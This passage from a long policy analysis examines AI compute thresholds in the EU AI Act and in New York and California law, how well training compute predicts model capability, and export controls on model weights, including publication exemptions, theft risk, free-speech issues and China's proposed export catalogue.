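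New York's amended RAISE Act gives the Department of Financial Services broad rulemaking power. An agency normally can't change a number in a statute unless the statute allows it, so changing the compute threshold would probably require another vote by the legislature. The department may still be able to influence which developers are covered by clarifying how they should count compute.

Letting officials set thresholds makes it easier to keep up with technology. American officials struggled to keep the supercomputer limits up to date in the 1990s, and a legislature with a full agenda is unlikely to do better. Officials can also consult technical experts and correct mistakes sooner. Before publishing its guidelines, the Commission raised its proposed threshold for general-purpose models because it had based the lower figure partly on research models from universities and non-profits, which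 it thought the Act shouldn't cover.

But officials might not use their power to revise the threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher one to reduce the burden on their own companies, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to one, although tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 within months, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

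The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* lists later dates for some high-risk systems, two new prohibitions and new enforcement powers for the AI Office. The Digital Omnibus did not change the compute threshold, which is still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. The Commission had preferred to keep the threshold separate from the wider effort to simplify EU digital rules.

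If the Commission raised the figure to 10^26, the company in the example would lose its systemic-risk status until it did the further training, unless the Commission designated the model. The change might be sensible if the model had fallen far behind the frontier. It would be harder to defend if its main purpose were to help a French or German developer, and the public couldn't tell from the number alone which reason had led to it. California's process at least requires legislators to vote publicly on a change.

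Large training runs take months and a great deal of money, and lowering a threshold could put a developer above it halfway through a run that was planned to stay below it. The AI Act has no rule like the one in 4E091 that kept the baseline from falling, though the period for objections would give developers some warning.

The legal form also affects how easily a later government can remove the duty. One president created the US federal reporting requirement by executive order, and the next revoked it by executive order on the first day of the new term. The European and state thresholds are in legislation, so removing them would take a new law, a successful court challenge or, for the state laws, an act of Congress that overrides them.

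## How well training compute tracks dangerous capability

California, New York and the European Union all treat training compute as a rough guide to how dangerous a model may be. A compute threshold works only if the models above it are generally more dangerous than the models below it. This was a fair assumption in 2023, when the thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations first appeared. By January 2026, a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations could easily outperform OpenAI's GPT-4 of 2023, which was trained with more than that.

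### The debate in 2024

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024) argued in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* that more training compute lowers a model's loss (its error when predicting text), that models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and that more capable models can do more harm. They accepted that each of these links is imperfect, which makes compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

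Heim and Koessler saw mostly practical advantages in using training compute. It can be estimated before training starts, and cloud companies can check it against their own records without seeing the model's design or data, so a large training run is hard to hide. Developers who cut compute to stay under a threshold would get a weaker model if they used the same methods. Compute also tracks cost. At 2024 prices, Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million in rented chips and 10^25 about $7 million, so a high threshold does not affect most small companies.

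They recommended using compute only as a first filter. Developers would test any model above the threshold, and the results would help decide which safeguards it needed. The EU similarly requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess their risks.

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Hooker called the thresholds shortsighted and expected them to fail. Small models were overtaking much larger ones. On one public leaderboard, the best score for a model with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Llama 3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which has more than 22 times as many parameters. Hooker also noted that no government had explained its choice of number, and that a model's compute count is the same with or without safety training.

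Comparing parameter counts exaggerates the gap in training compute, because Meta trained its small model on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developer used about 3.5 trillion. The usual formula gives roughly 7 × 10^23 operations for the Llama model and 4 × 10^24 for Falcon. Falcon, the weaker model, still used about five times as much compute, which is awkward for a threshold that treats compute as a proxy for capability.

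Both papers relied on the same estimate, that techniques applied after the main training run can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. Hooker saw this as a reason to distrust thresholds. Heim and Koessler thought regulators could allow for future improvements with a roughly tenfold safety margin. They expected such techniques to improve gradually, and doubted that they would let a model skip several generations of scaling. They also recommended leaving later training out of the compute count, because it usually added only about 1%. A few months afterwards, in September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which rely heavily on later training.

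### Compute and ability since 2023

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, combines scores from many benchmarks into a single capability index. The table compares this index with Epoch's estimates of training compute.

| Model | Released | Weights | Training compute | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | closed | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | closed | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 |
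| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | May 2025 | open | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | closed | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | closed | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | open | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | open | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

The European threshold of 10^25 covers GPT-4 but not Kimi K2.5, which scores 22 points higher. Any threshold low enough to cover Kimi K2.5 would also cover GPT-4. Kimi K2.5 used about 1/86 of Grok 4's training compute, yet their scores are too close to tell apart. The compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, but a fivefold error would still leave a large gap in compute.

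Compute seems to be a better guide to capability among models of the same age. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. Many of the companies that make these open-weight models have far less computing power than their American rivals. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that better methods probably can't make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. Asking who used the most compute is therefore a reasonable way for a regulator to find this year's most capable models. A fixed threshold in a law, however, applies to models from different years, and compute is a poor guide to how their capabilities compare.

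The index measures general ability, such as answering science questions and writing software, not how much a model would help someone make a weapon. Compute is a less direct indicator of that help than of general ability.

### How fast the required compute falls

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. They design better architectures, choose a better balance between the number of weights and the amount of text, and filter or write better training data.

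Suppose a certain ability takes C operations to train today, and the amount falls by a factor of g each year. After t years it takes C / g^t operations. The amount has fallen tenfold when g^t = 10, so:

t = ln 10 / ln g

At g = 3, that is 2.303 / 1.099, or about 2.1 years.

Estimates of g vary widely, partly because they measure different things. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes an influential 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, who studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and counted only pre-training. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, which means it fell by a little under a factor of 3 a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a capability index and more recent models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025)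 looks at 2023 to 2025 and follows the model that reached each level of ability with the least training compute.

At the low end, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) analysed a contest to train a small language model to a set accuracy as fast as possible. All entrants use the same training data, so the contest isolates improvements in the method.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) reviews most of this evidence and gives a best guess of 10 for all training, including post-training. It puts an 80% probability on a figure between 2 and 50.

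| Estimate | g | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, small models, fixed data | 1.6 | 4.9 years |
| Gundlach, with better data | 2.2 | 2.9 years |
| Ho and colleagues, pre-training only | 3 | 2.1 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6 | 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | 1 year |
| MIRI, median | 16 | 10 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | 7 months |

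The figure of 10^26 operations dates from October 2023. If g has been 3 since then, an ability that needed 10^26 operations at the time now needs about 3 × 10^24. If g has been 10, it needs about 8 × 10^22. If g had been 60, it would need about 3 × 10^20, which a single A100 chip at full speed could perform in under two weeks. That is hard to believe, so the highest estimates probably describe short periods or particular benchmarks.

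### Why the estimates disagree

Researchers have little data because few developers disclose their training compute and models soon reach the top score on most benchmarks. Extrapolating from a single pair of models can give an absurd result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the compute, by the estimate Epoch AI used in its review. At that rate, the compute needed for similar performance would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year.

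Some developers also have better methods than others at any given time, and this difference can show up in a statistical model as progress over time. One critic calculated that correcting for it could make the growth rate up to nine times lower than a published estimate. Developers can train for the benchmarks too, which makes progress look faster than it is in ordinary use.

There is a deeper dispute about what causes the gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), an earlier paper by Gundlach and colleagues, attributes most of them to two improvements that help large models more than small ones. These were a better balance between the number of weights and the amount of training text, and the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, which today's language models use. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 training operations and 26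 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a total gain of 6,930 times between 2012 and 2023. Improvements that grow with scale contributed a factor of about 2,700, and everything else contributed a factor of only 2.6.

On this view, the required compute fell quickly partly because developers kept building larger models. It might fall more slowly if they stopped, and a developer with a small budget would benefit less. But the evidence relies on a large extrapolation, from experiments of up to 10^18 operations to 10^23, which is still a hundred times below the European threshold.

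For a threshold meant to catch a particular danger, the relevant rate is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing ability falls. Other developers can use better data, post-training and another model's answers to catch up, so this rate is probably higher than the pre-training figure of 3. Epoch AI's estimate of 10 seems reasonable as a single number, but the threshold would become outdated even at a much lower rate. At g = 2, the compute needed falls tenfold in 3.3 years, which is about the present age of the 10^26 figure. Officials had to raise the supercomputer limits of the 1990s at a comparable speed, though mostly because ordinary machines were getting faster.

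### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

In reinforcement learning, a developer gives a pre-trained model problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics or programming tasks. The model tries each problem many times, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This is how reasoning models learn to work through a problem at length before answering.

In a review, Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models were roughly ten times as compute-efficient as earlier models on two benchmarks, one of graduate-level science questions and one of mathematics. The top score on its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

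Reinforcement learning also allowed OpenAI to make GPT-5 stronger than GPT-4.5 with less compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. A regulator who looked only at compute would therefore have been less concerned about GPT-5 than about GPT-4.5. If the estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 operations is right, GPT-5 was also below the threshold of 10^26 used in California and New York, though it would be above the threshold if the true figure were more than about 50% higher.

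The European and American laws count training done after pre-training, so developers can't hide operations in reinforcement learning. The drift between compute and capability comes from getting more ability out of each operation. A law that followed Heim and Koessler's advice and counted only pre-training would now miss much more. But the fall in training compute between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 was probably a one-off. When Epoch AI explained it in September 2025, it expected GPT-6 to need more compute.

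### Computation at the time of use

A model can also become more capable after training by doing more computation for each answer, such as writing a longer chain of reasoning or producing many answers and picking the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing laws that set training-compute thresholds and finds that none of them attaches a duty to this computation, known as inference.

Answering a question takes far less compute than training the model. Producing one token takes about two operations per weight, so a 1,000-token answer from Meta's 405-billion-parameter model takes about 8 × 10^14 operations. Using 10,000 times as much compute on a single question would take about 8 × 10^18 operations, roughly a five-millionth of what Meta used to train the model.

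*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) explains that performance usually levels off as inference compute increases, unless researchers find ways to use the extra computation. A model like GPT-4 probably couldn't use 100,000 times as much. But the paper also reproduces a test in which performance kept improving over a 10,000-fold increase. Reasoning models are better at using extra computation because developers train them to think for longer.

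How much this matters depends on the danger. A company that serves millions of users can't afford to spend 10,000 times as much on every answer, but a criminal looking for one serious flaw in a bank's software may need only a few good answers and could pay for them.

Lawmakers would find it hard to add inference to the count because, unlike training compute, it depends on the user, who may run a downloaded copy of the model on private hardware. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests that a law could keep the 10^26 threshold and add a lower one for some systems. The lower threshold would also count training operations, so it would have to allow for how much inference users might later run.

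### What distillation saves

Distillation lets a developer benefit from someone else's compute. DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to train smaller models based on Qwen2.5, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Epoch AI reports the smaller models' scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, and on the benchmarks MATH and GPQA Diamond.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
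|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

About 4 billion tokens of R1's output are enough to copy a new ability into another model. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on them takes about 8 × 10^20 operations, or a five-thousandth of the compute used for R1. This comparison understates the compute needed for distillation because it excludes the far larger amount Alibaba had already used to train the base model. Still, copying the new ability took very little additional compute.

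The smallest model kept most of the score on MATH but lost more than half of it on GPQA. Epoch AI similarly finds that distillation saved several orders of magnitude of pre-training compute on MATH, but probably saves only a factor of several across a broad range of tasks. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could match the teacher across the board.

This is only partly reassuring, because someone planning an attack may need just one narrow ability. A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that models distilled without permission do not replicate the full performance of the original, although they can look comparable on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026) replies in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this is no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity skills of the Chinese model GLM 5.1. If so, distillation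 works well in cybersecurity, the field that worried officials about Fable 5.

*Beyond Training* lists other known ways to build a highly capable model below a threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller model or reusing parts of existing ones. A developer might use them only to save money, with no intention of evading the law.

### Specialised models

A model trained for one field can be dangerous with far less compute than a general-purpose one. Heim and Koessler noted that specialised biological tools, such as programs that predict protein structures, need about a hundredth of the compute that general models do. The quality of their training data matters much more, and researchers know little about how their abilities grow with compute.

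Hooker found that the threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models in President Biden's executive order was both too broad and too easy to avoid. One model, xTrimoPGLM, exceeded it about sixfold without posing a clearly different risk from earlier models. A developer could avoid the threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data. Galactica, a general science model with 120 billion parameters, could work with biological sequences but probably didn't count as a biological model under the order.

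Epoch AI searched for models trained with more than 10^25 operations and found none in biology. The general thresholds in force today are therefore very unlikely to cover a specialised biological model, regardless of its capabilities.

### How many models are above the thresholds

In mid-2025, the same search identified 33 publicly disclosed models that had probably taken at least 10^25 operations to train, and 22 more that might have. This is a minimum for late 2026 because developers have released many models since then. At least four of the 33 have published weights: Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, Mistral Large 2 and Grok-2.

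Two models on the list are estimated at more than 10^26: Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. Grok 4, released slightly later, is also estimated at more than 10^26. All three were closed-weight at launch.

Only projections are available for more recent totals. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) expected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects 165 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, with a range of 103 to 306, and 81 above 10^26. These projections may prove too high, because developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

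Estimates of training compute have become uncertain, as the largest open-weight model, Kimi K3, shows. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that the model, announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. If its developer trained it on 30 trillion tokens, it would pass 10^25 operations with about 56 billion active parameters and 10^26 with about 560 billion. If it uses about 3% of its weights for each token, as Trinity Large does, it would have about 90 billion active parameters and a total of about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, between the two thresholds. This is only a rough guess because the token count is an assumption.

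Outsiders increasingly have to estimate training compute, because developers of the most capable models now often withhold parameter counts and the size of the training data. Epoch AI inferred the compute of several models on its list from their benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2. Such estimates also can't show that compute tracks ability, because the method assumes that it does.

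### Catching harmless models and missing dangerous ones

A compute threshold can cover models that pose little risk or miss dangerous ones, and most fixes for one problem make the other worse. As compute gets cheaper, more low-risk models cross the threshold. Better methods also allow more dangerous models to be trained below it.

Raising the threshold reduces the number of harmless models it covers. Heim and Koessler discuss raising it automatically so that it stays at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run. Hooker suggests a similar rule that would select a fixed percentage of each year's models. Both rules would keep the regulator's workload manageable and stop covering older models such as GPT-4.

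But if the threshold is indexed to growth in training compute, models with a given dangerous ability can quickly fall below it. Heim and Koessler put that growth at about four times a year. If the threshold rises at that rate while the compute needed for the ability falls threefold a year, the ratio between them grows twelvefold a year. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the ratio grows fortyfold. This may be acceptable for some cyberattacks if defenders use the newest models to fix the flaws that older ones can find. It is much harder to accept for biological weapons, because a model that can help someone make one doesn't become safer when a better model comes out.

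Lowering the threshold from 10^25 to 10^23 operations would have covered about ten times as many models in 2025, most of them harmless. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that year that were probably above 10^23, compared with 33 above 10^25. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that thresholds must come down as efficiency improves, but warns that this can't continue forever. Eventually a dangerous model might need so little compute that a developer could train it on a small, unmonitored cluster.

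Regulators could also adjust the count for efficiency. "Effective compute" is the amount of compute a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with older methods. It would rank Kimi K2.5 above GPT-4, so in principle it helps with both errors. But to calculate it, a regulator has to choose a measure of performance and wait until the model is finished. Heim and Koessler advised against using it in regulation for now. Hooker's proposed risk index, which combines several measures, has similar difficulties.

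A low threshold followed by tests deals with both errors more directly. The threshold catches more of the models that might be dangerous, and the tests release those that prove harmless. Heim and Koessler proposed something similar in 2024, and the evidence since then supports their idea of a first filter better than their expectation of slow change. The drawback is that somebody has to test hundreds of models, so the first round would have to be quick and cheap.

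Tests can't catch everything that a count of training compute misses. A specialised biological model would still need its own rule, because it may fall below even a low threshold. For general models, testers would have to allow far more computation per answer than ordinary users pay for. Otherwise they might clear a model that becomes dangerous when someone runs it 10,000 times as long on each answer.

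## Copying, publication and rival suppliers of model weights

Even with a better threshold and tests that identified every dangerous model, an export-control list would still need an item that governments can control. Under 4E091 that item was a file of weights. A company that sends a file keeps the original, and the recipient can copy it again at almost no cost, whereas a company that ships a centrifuge rotor no longer has it and needs more steel to make another.

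### No quantity to account for

Nuclear inspectors compare the material they find at a plant with the amount its records imply:

expected stock = opening stock + receipts − shipments

Suppose a plant has 100 kg of plutonium and somebody steals 8 kg, roughly the amount the IAEA associates with one bomb. Inspectors would expect 100 kg and find 92. The same check is useless for a stolen model, because the developer still has the file after the theft.

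Copying is also fast. A connection of 10 gigabits per second can transfer Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, which takes up 810 gigabytes, in eleven minutes. Memorandum A exempts small yearly quantities of uranium, but a similar exemption makes no sense for weights, since any number of copies can be made from one.

A working copy of the weights can differ from the original. Rounding each weight from two bytes to one halves the file to about 405 gigabytes, usually with little loss of ability, and further training also changes the numbers. A cloud company that searched its disks for an exact copy of the original would miss both versions.

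In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA models only to approved researchers. About a week later, somebody posted them on a public forum. Meta still had the weights, but it couldn't recall the copies.

### Theft and security levels

Developers have to prevent theft where they store the weights, because an inventory can't reveal it. RAND's 2024 study identified 38 ways a thief could steal weights. *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, groups these into nine categories, such as running unauthorised code and misusing login details.

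RAND also defined five security levels by the attackers a developer could withstand. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains three of them. Level 1 stops amateurs, level 3 stops cybercrime groups and disloyal insiders, and level 5 is for a developer that a foreign state has made a priority target.

Export controls are mainly meant to keep technology from hostile states, so the relevant standard for the most dangerous models is probably level 5. A developer at level 3 might be able to protect its weights from criminals but not from a government to which a licensing officer would refuse exports.

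A licence could require the recipient to reach a certain security level, much as nuclear suppliers require safeguards. The storage rules attached to 4E091 were an attempt at this. But an assessor who certifies a data centre can judge only how hard a theft would be, while nuclear inspectors can also find out whether material is missing.

Every authorised copy of a model's weights adds another place they can be stolen from. To use invented figures, if ten sites each had a 2% chance of theft in a year, and the risks were independent, the chance of theft from at least one site would be about 18%. Licensing one more data centre therefore adds some risk, even if it is well secured.

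A rival could train an equivalent model without obtaining the original weights if it had enough chips and the "algorithmic insights", the know-how that lets a developer train a better model. In a later study, RAND found these insights harder to protect than weights because they are spread out, although it thought developers could still reduce the risk substantially.

### How the "published" exclusion works

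Published weights do not need to be stolen, and they fall outside American export-control law. *The Open-Weight Paradox* traces the exemption in 4E091 to section 734.7(a) of the EAR, which defines "published" technology and software. An item counts as published if the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, and posting it on a website that anyone can visit is enough.

An item that meets this test is generally not "subject to the EAR", so the exporter doesn't have to consider its code, destination or possible exceptions. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic relied on a regulation that applies only to items subject to the EAR. If Anthropic had already published the weights of Fable 5, Commerce could not have used that regulation to restrict them.

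The definition leaves some intermediate cases. Weights that a developer gives only to approved applicants, who must promise not to share them, are not published. A model probably still counts as published if its licence limits how people use it but lets them pass it on. The developer also doesn't have to release everything for the model to count. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the information about training data that a widely used definition of open source requires.

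The US government has so far chosen not to restrict published weights. In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, suggested that the administration opposed export controls on them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). In 2026 some officials suggested restricting Chinese open-weight models in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* describes a successful campaign against this by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association. It argues that the campaign went too far, because it also seems to have helped exclude open-weight models from the government's review of AI risks. Mozilla reports that the government considered a ban and decided against it.

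### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

A control on closed weights protects them only until an equally capable model is free to download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index of general ability to measure how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. For each open-weight model, Raschka measured the time from the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score to the day the open model's weights came out.

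| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

Open-weight models fall further behind closed ones each day until somebody publishes the weights of a stronger model. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December. It scored 337, compared with 368 for the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

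Fable 5 first reached Ergo's score when it was released in June, but it took Fable 5.1 to reach Kimi's. So less than five months after Commerce required a licence for Fable 5, anyone could download a model that scored higher on this index.

Other measures give a longer delay. Mozilla estimated that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months, using data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a person. Closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models could at the same time. Task length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but the trends are too short to be a reliable basis for this forecast.

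The delay is longer in cybersecurity, the field that worried officials in June. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the Chinese GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. With the same delay, an open-weight model would match Fable 5's cyber skills around the end of 2026.

All these figures depend on benchmarks. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against judging models from different years with one set of tests, because each test reflects the period in which it was designed. But they think the recent progress is real. In their view, nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agentic tasks that customers pay closed developers for. Raschka adds that closed developers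 may have had stronger models in private. A thief who stole one would gain a longer lead than the public scores suggest.

### What export controls can still reach

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Khawam argues that export controls can still work only "at the right chokepoints", meaning points in the supply chain where a restriction has some effect.

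The most obvious opportunity for control comes before publication, while the developer holds the only copies. A government could then require a review or refuse permission, but only for developers within its jurisdiction. The United States gives up this opportunity because its exclusion lets developers publish without asking.

Controls could also apply to chips. The November 2026 rule on rented chips can slow a foreign developer that wants to train and publish a large model, but not someone who only wants to run the published model. Limits on very heavy use of hosted models could also slow distillation, if the law allows them.

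Export controls can sometimes restrict people's assistance more easily than the movement of files. The EAR restrict Americans from supporting certain foreign weapons and military-intelligence activities, even when the items involved are not subject to the EAR. An American engineer could therefore need a licence to help a foreign intelligence service adapt a model it had lawfully downloaded.

None of these measures can retrieve a published model, and extending licences to open-weight models would have serious drawbacks. Just Security's *Blanket Bans on Software Exports* objects that developers would have to check who their users were, which would destroy open access. It adds that the controls would do little about domestic misuse. In a separate article, Just Security concludes that export controls "may buy time" but can no longer determine which country leads in AI.

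### Whether weights are speech

An American requirement to get a licence before publishing weights could also violate the First Amendment. In the encryption cases, judges protected source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That reasoning applies less easily to weights, since nobody can learn what their author thinks by reading billions of numbers.

Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that weights generally express nothing, so a law can restrict their transmission because of the dangerous capabilities they provide. It points out that courts have upheld such restrictions even for source code, which is far more expressive.

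Another essay in Lawfare takes the opposite view. It argues that language models have a claim to count as "pure speech" because they model expressive activity. Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a restriction serves a compelling interest and goes no further than necessary. The essay accepts that governments can regulate AI systems, but says lawmakers should be precise about which part they are regulating.

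Rozenshtein's position seems stronger for a private sale of weights, where the buyer wants a working product, than for publication. Researchers study published weights to learn how models work, in roughly the way cryptographers use one another's code. A paper that explains how to train a model is plainly speech, so a government would find it very hard to require a license to share the know-how that RAND considers harder to protect than weights.

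In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme anyway. This is sensible, because otherwise a court could strike down the whole scheme years after companies had started to rely on it.

Earlier cases show what the protections might look like. In *Bernstein* the judges objected to officials' wide discretion, the lack of a firm deadline and the lack of court review. The Supreme Court's 1965 decision on film censorship, *Freedman v. Maryland*, also put the burden on the censor to go to court and prove that the law didn't protect the film. A scheme for weights would therefore need:

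- published criteria for granting or refusing a licence
- a short, fixed time limit for the decision
- prompt review by a court
- a rule that the government must justify a refusal

4E091 had a numerical threshold, but its presumption of denial put the burden on many applicants. A free-speech challenge would still have been difficult, since developers could publish without a licence. The June letter had no published criteria. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual court review of agency action, so a new scheme would probably need its own legislation.

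A short review deadline would have a practical benefit as well as a constitutional one. If open-weight models trail closed ones by two to six months, a six-month review could last longer than the advantage it was meant to protect.

### The missing supplier group

A licence requirement in one country may send buyers to another. In *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, Cody (2026) draws this lesson from the June letter, which was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. Nuclear suppliers had the same worry about competitors when they formed the Zangger Committee.

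There is no equivalent committee for AI. The Wassenaar Arrangement would be the natural place to list model weights, since its members already coordinate controls on computers and encryption, but it has no known entry for them. Its members decide by consensus, so adding one would need Russia's consent. The entry still wouldn't bind China, which is not a member and publishes the strongest open-weight models.

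A smaller group could act without Russia, as the United States and several allies did in 2024 when they introduced similar national controls on quantum computers outside the Wassenaar process. Doing the same for AI weights would cover the main American developers and perhaps some European ones, but it would leave out China as well as Russia.

Export controls have a better foundation for chips than for model weights. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of what CoCom can teach about export controls against China, describes the argument that China's dependence on imported chip technology gives the United States and its allies leverage, but questions whether the controls are as powerful as their supporters say. China has no comparable dependence on imported weights, because Chinese developers make their own.

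They also have commercial reasons to keep publishing. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares their strategy to that of the telecoms company Huawei: they give the weights away, sell related products and services, and benefit when customers come to depend on these. A developer that agrees not to publish has to find another way to attract customers, whereas a nuclear exporter can demand safeguards and still sell its reactor. If the developer does publish, there is no particular buyer on whom to impose conditions.

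### China's controls on its own models

On 16 October 2026, China proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The technologies concern large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The public could comment until 15 November.

The registration requirement in the announcement by China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) took effect immediately and applies until the revised catalogue takes effect. Exporters must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or let it pass into foreign control. They must name the recipient and the country, describe the technology and its intended use, and estimate the value of the deal.

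The proposal names some capabilities directly. It would prohibit AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code and restrict AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. In Ifeng's *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions on the Export Catalogue* (2026), the ministry explains that attackers could use such technology against critical infrastructure and that it could harm everyone's security if non-state groups obtained it. American officials had a similar concern about Fable 5.

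A Xinhua report by Xie and Huang (2026), *Commerce Ministry Explains Revised Export Catalogue*, describes how the rules would treat different ways of taking a restricted model abroad. The table compares these rules with 4E091.

| Transfer | US entry 4E091 | Chinese proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Installing the model on a foreign customer's computers | licence, with an exception for many allied companies | counts as an export and needs a licence |
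| Installing it on the developer's own cloud abroad | exception available for American and allied companies | automatic licence possible |
| Access through a website or API | not covered | not covered |
| Publishing new weights | no licence | automatic licence |
| Weights already public | not covered | not covered |

The American and Chinese governments reached similar answers without an agreement, and a future supplier group could build on that. They differ mainly in how they treat new publications. An American developer could publish without telling anyone, while a Chinese developer would have to apply first, even if approval was almost automatic. DeepSeek and MiniMax have already completed registration for open release and overseas licensing, according to a state-affiliated account quoted in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

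The proposal's purpose doesn't seem much like that of a nuclear trigger list. The ministry promises to remove technologies that are no longer advanced, which makes sense for protecting a commercial lead but less sense for preventing cyberattacks, since an old attack tool can remain dangerous. The ministry has also promised easier exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is so far a reason to share AI technology more freely.

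Beijing could still use the application step to hold back particular models. If it had stopped Chinese developers from publishing their best ones, the strongest open-weight model on 3 December might have been Ergo, and the delay by Raschka's measure would have been 177 days instead of 93.

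## Proposed lines based on compute caps, capability tests and perplexity

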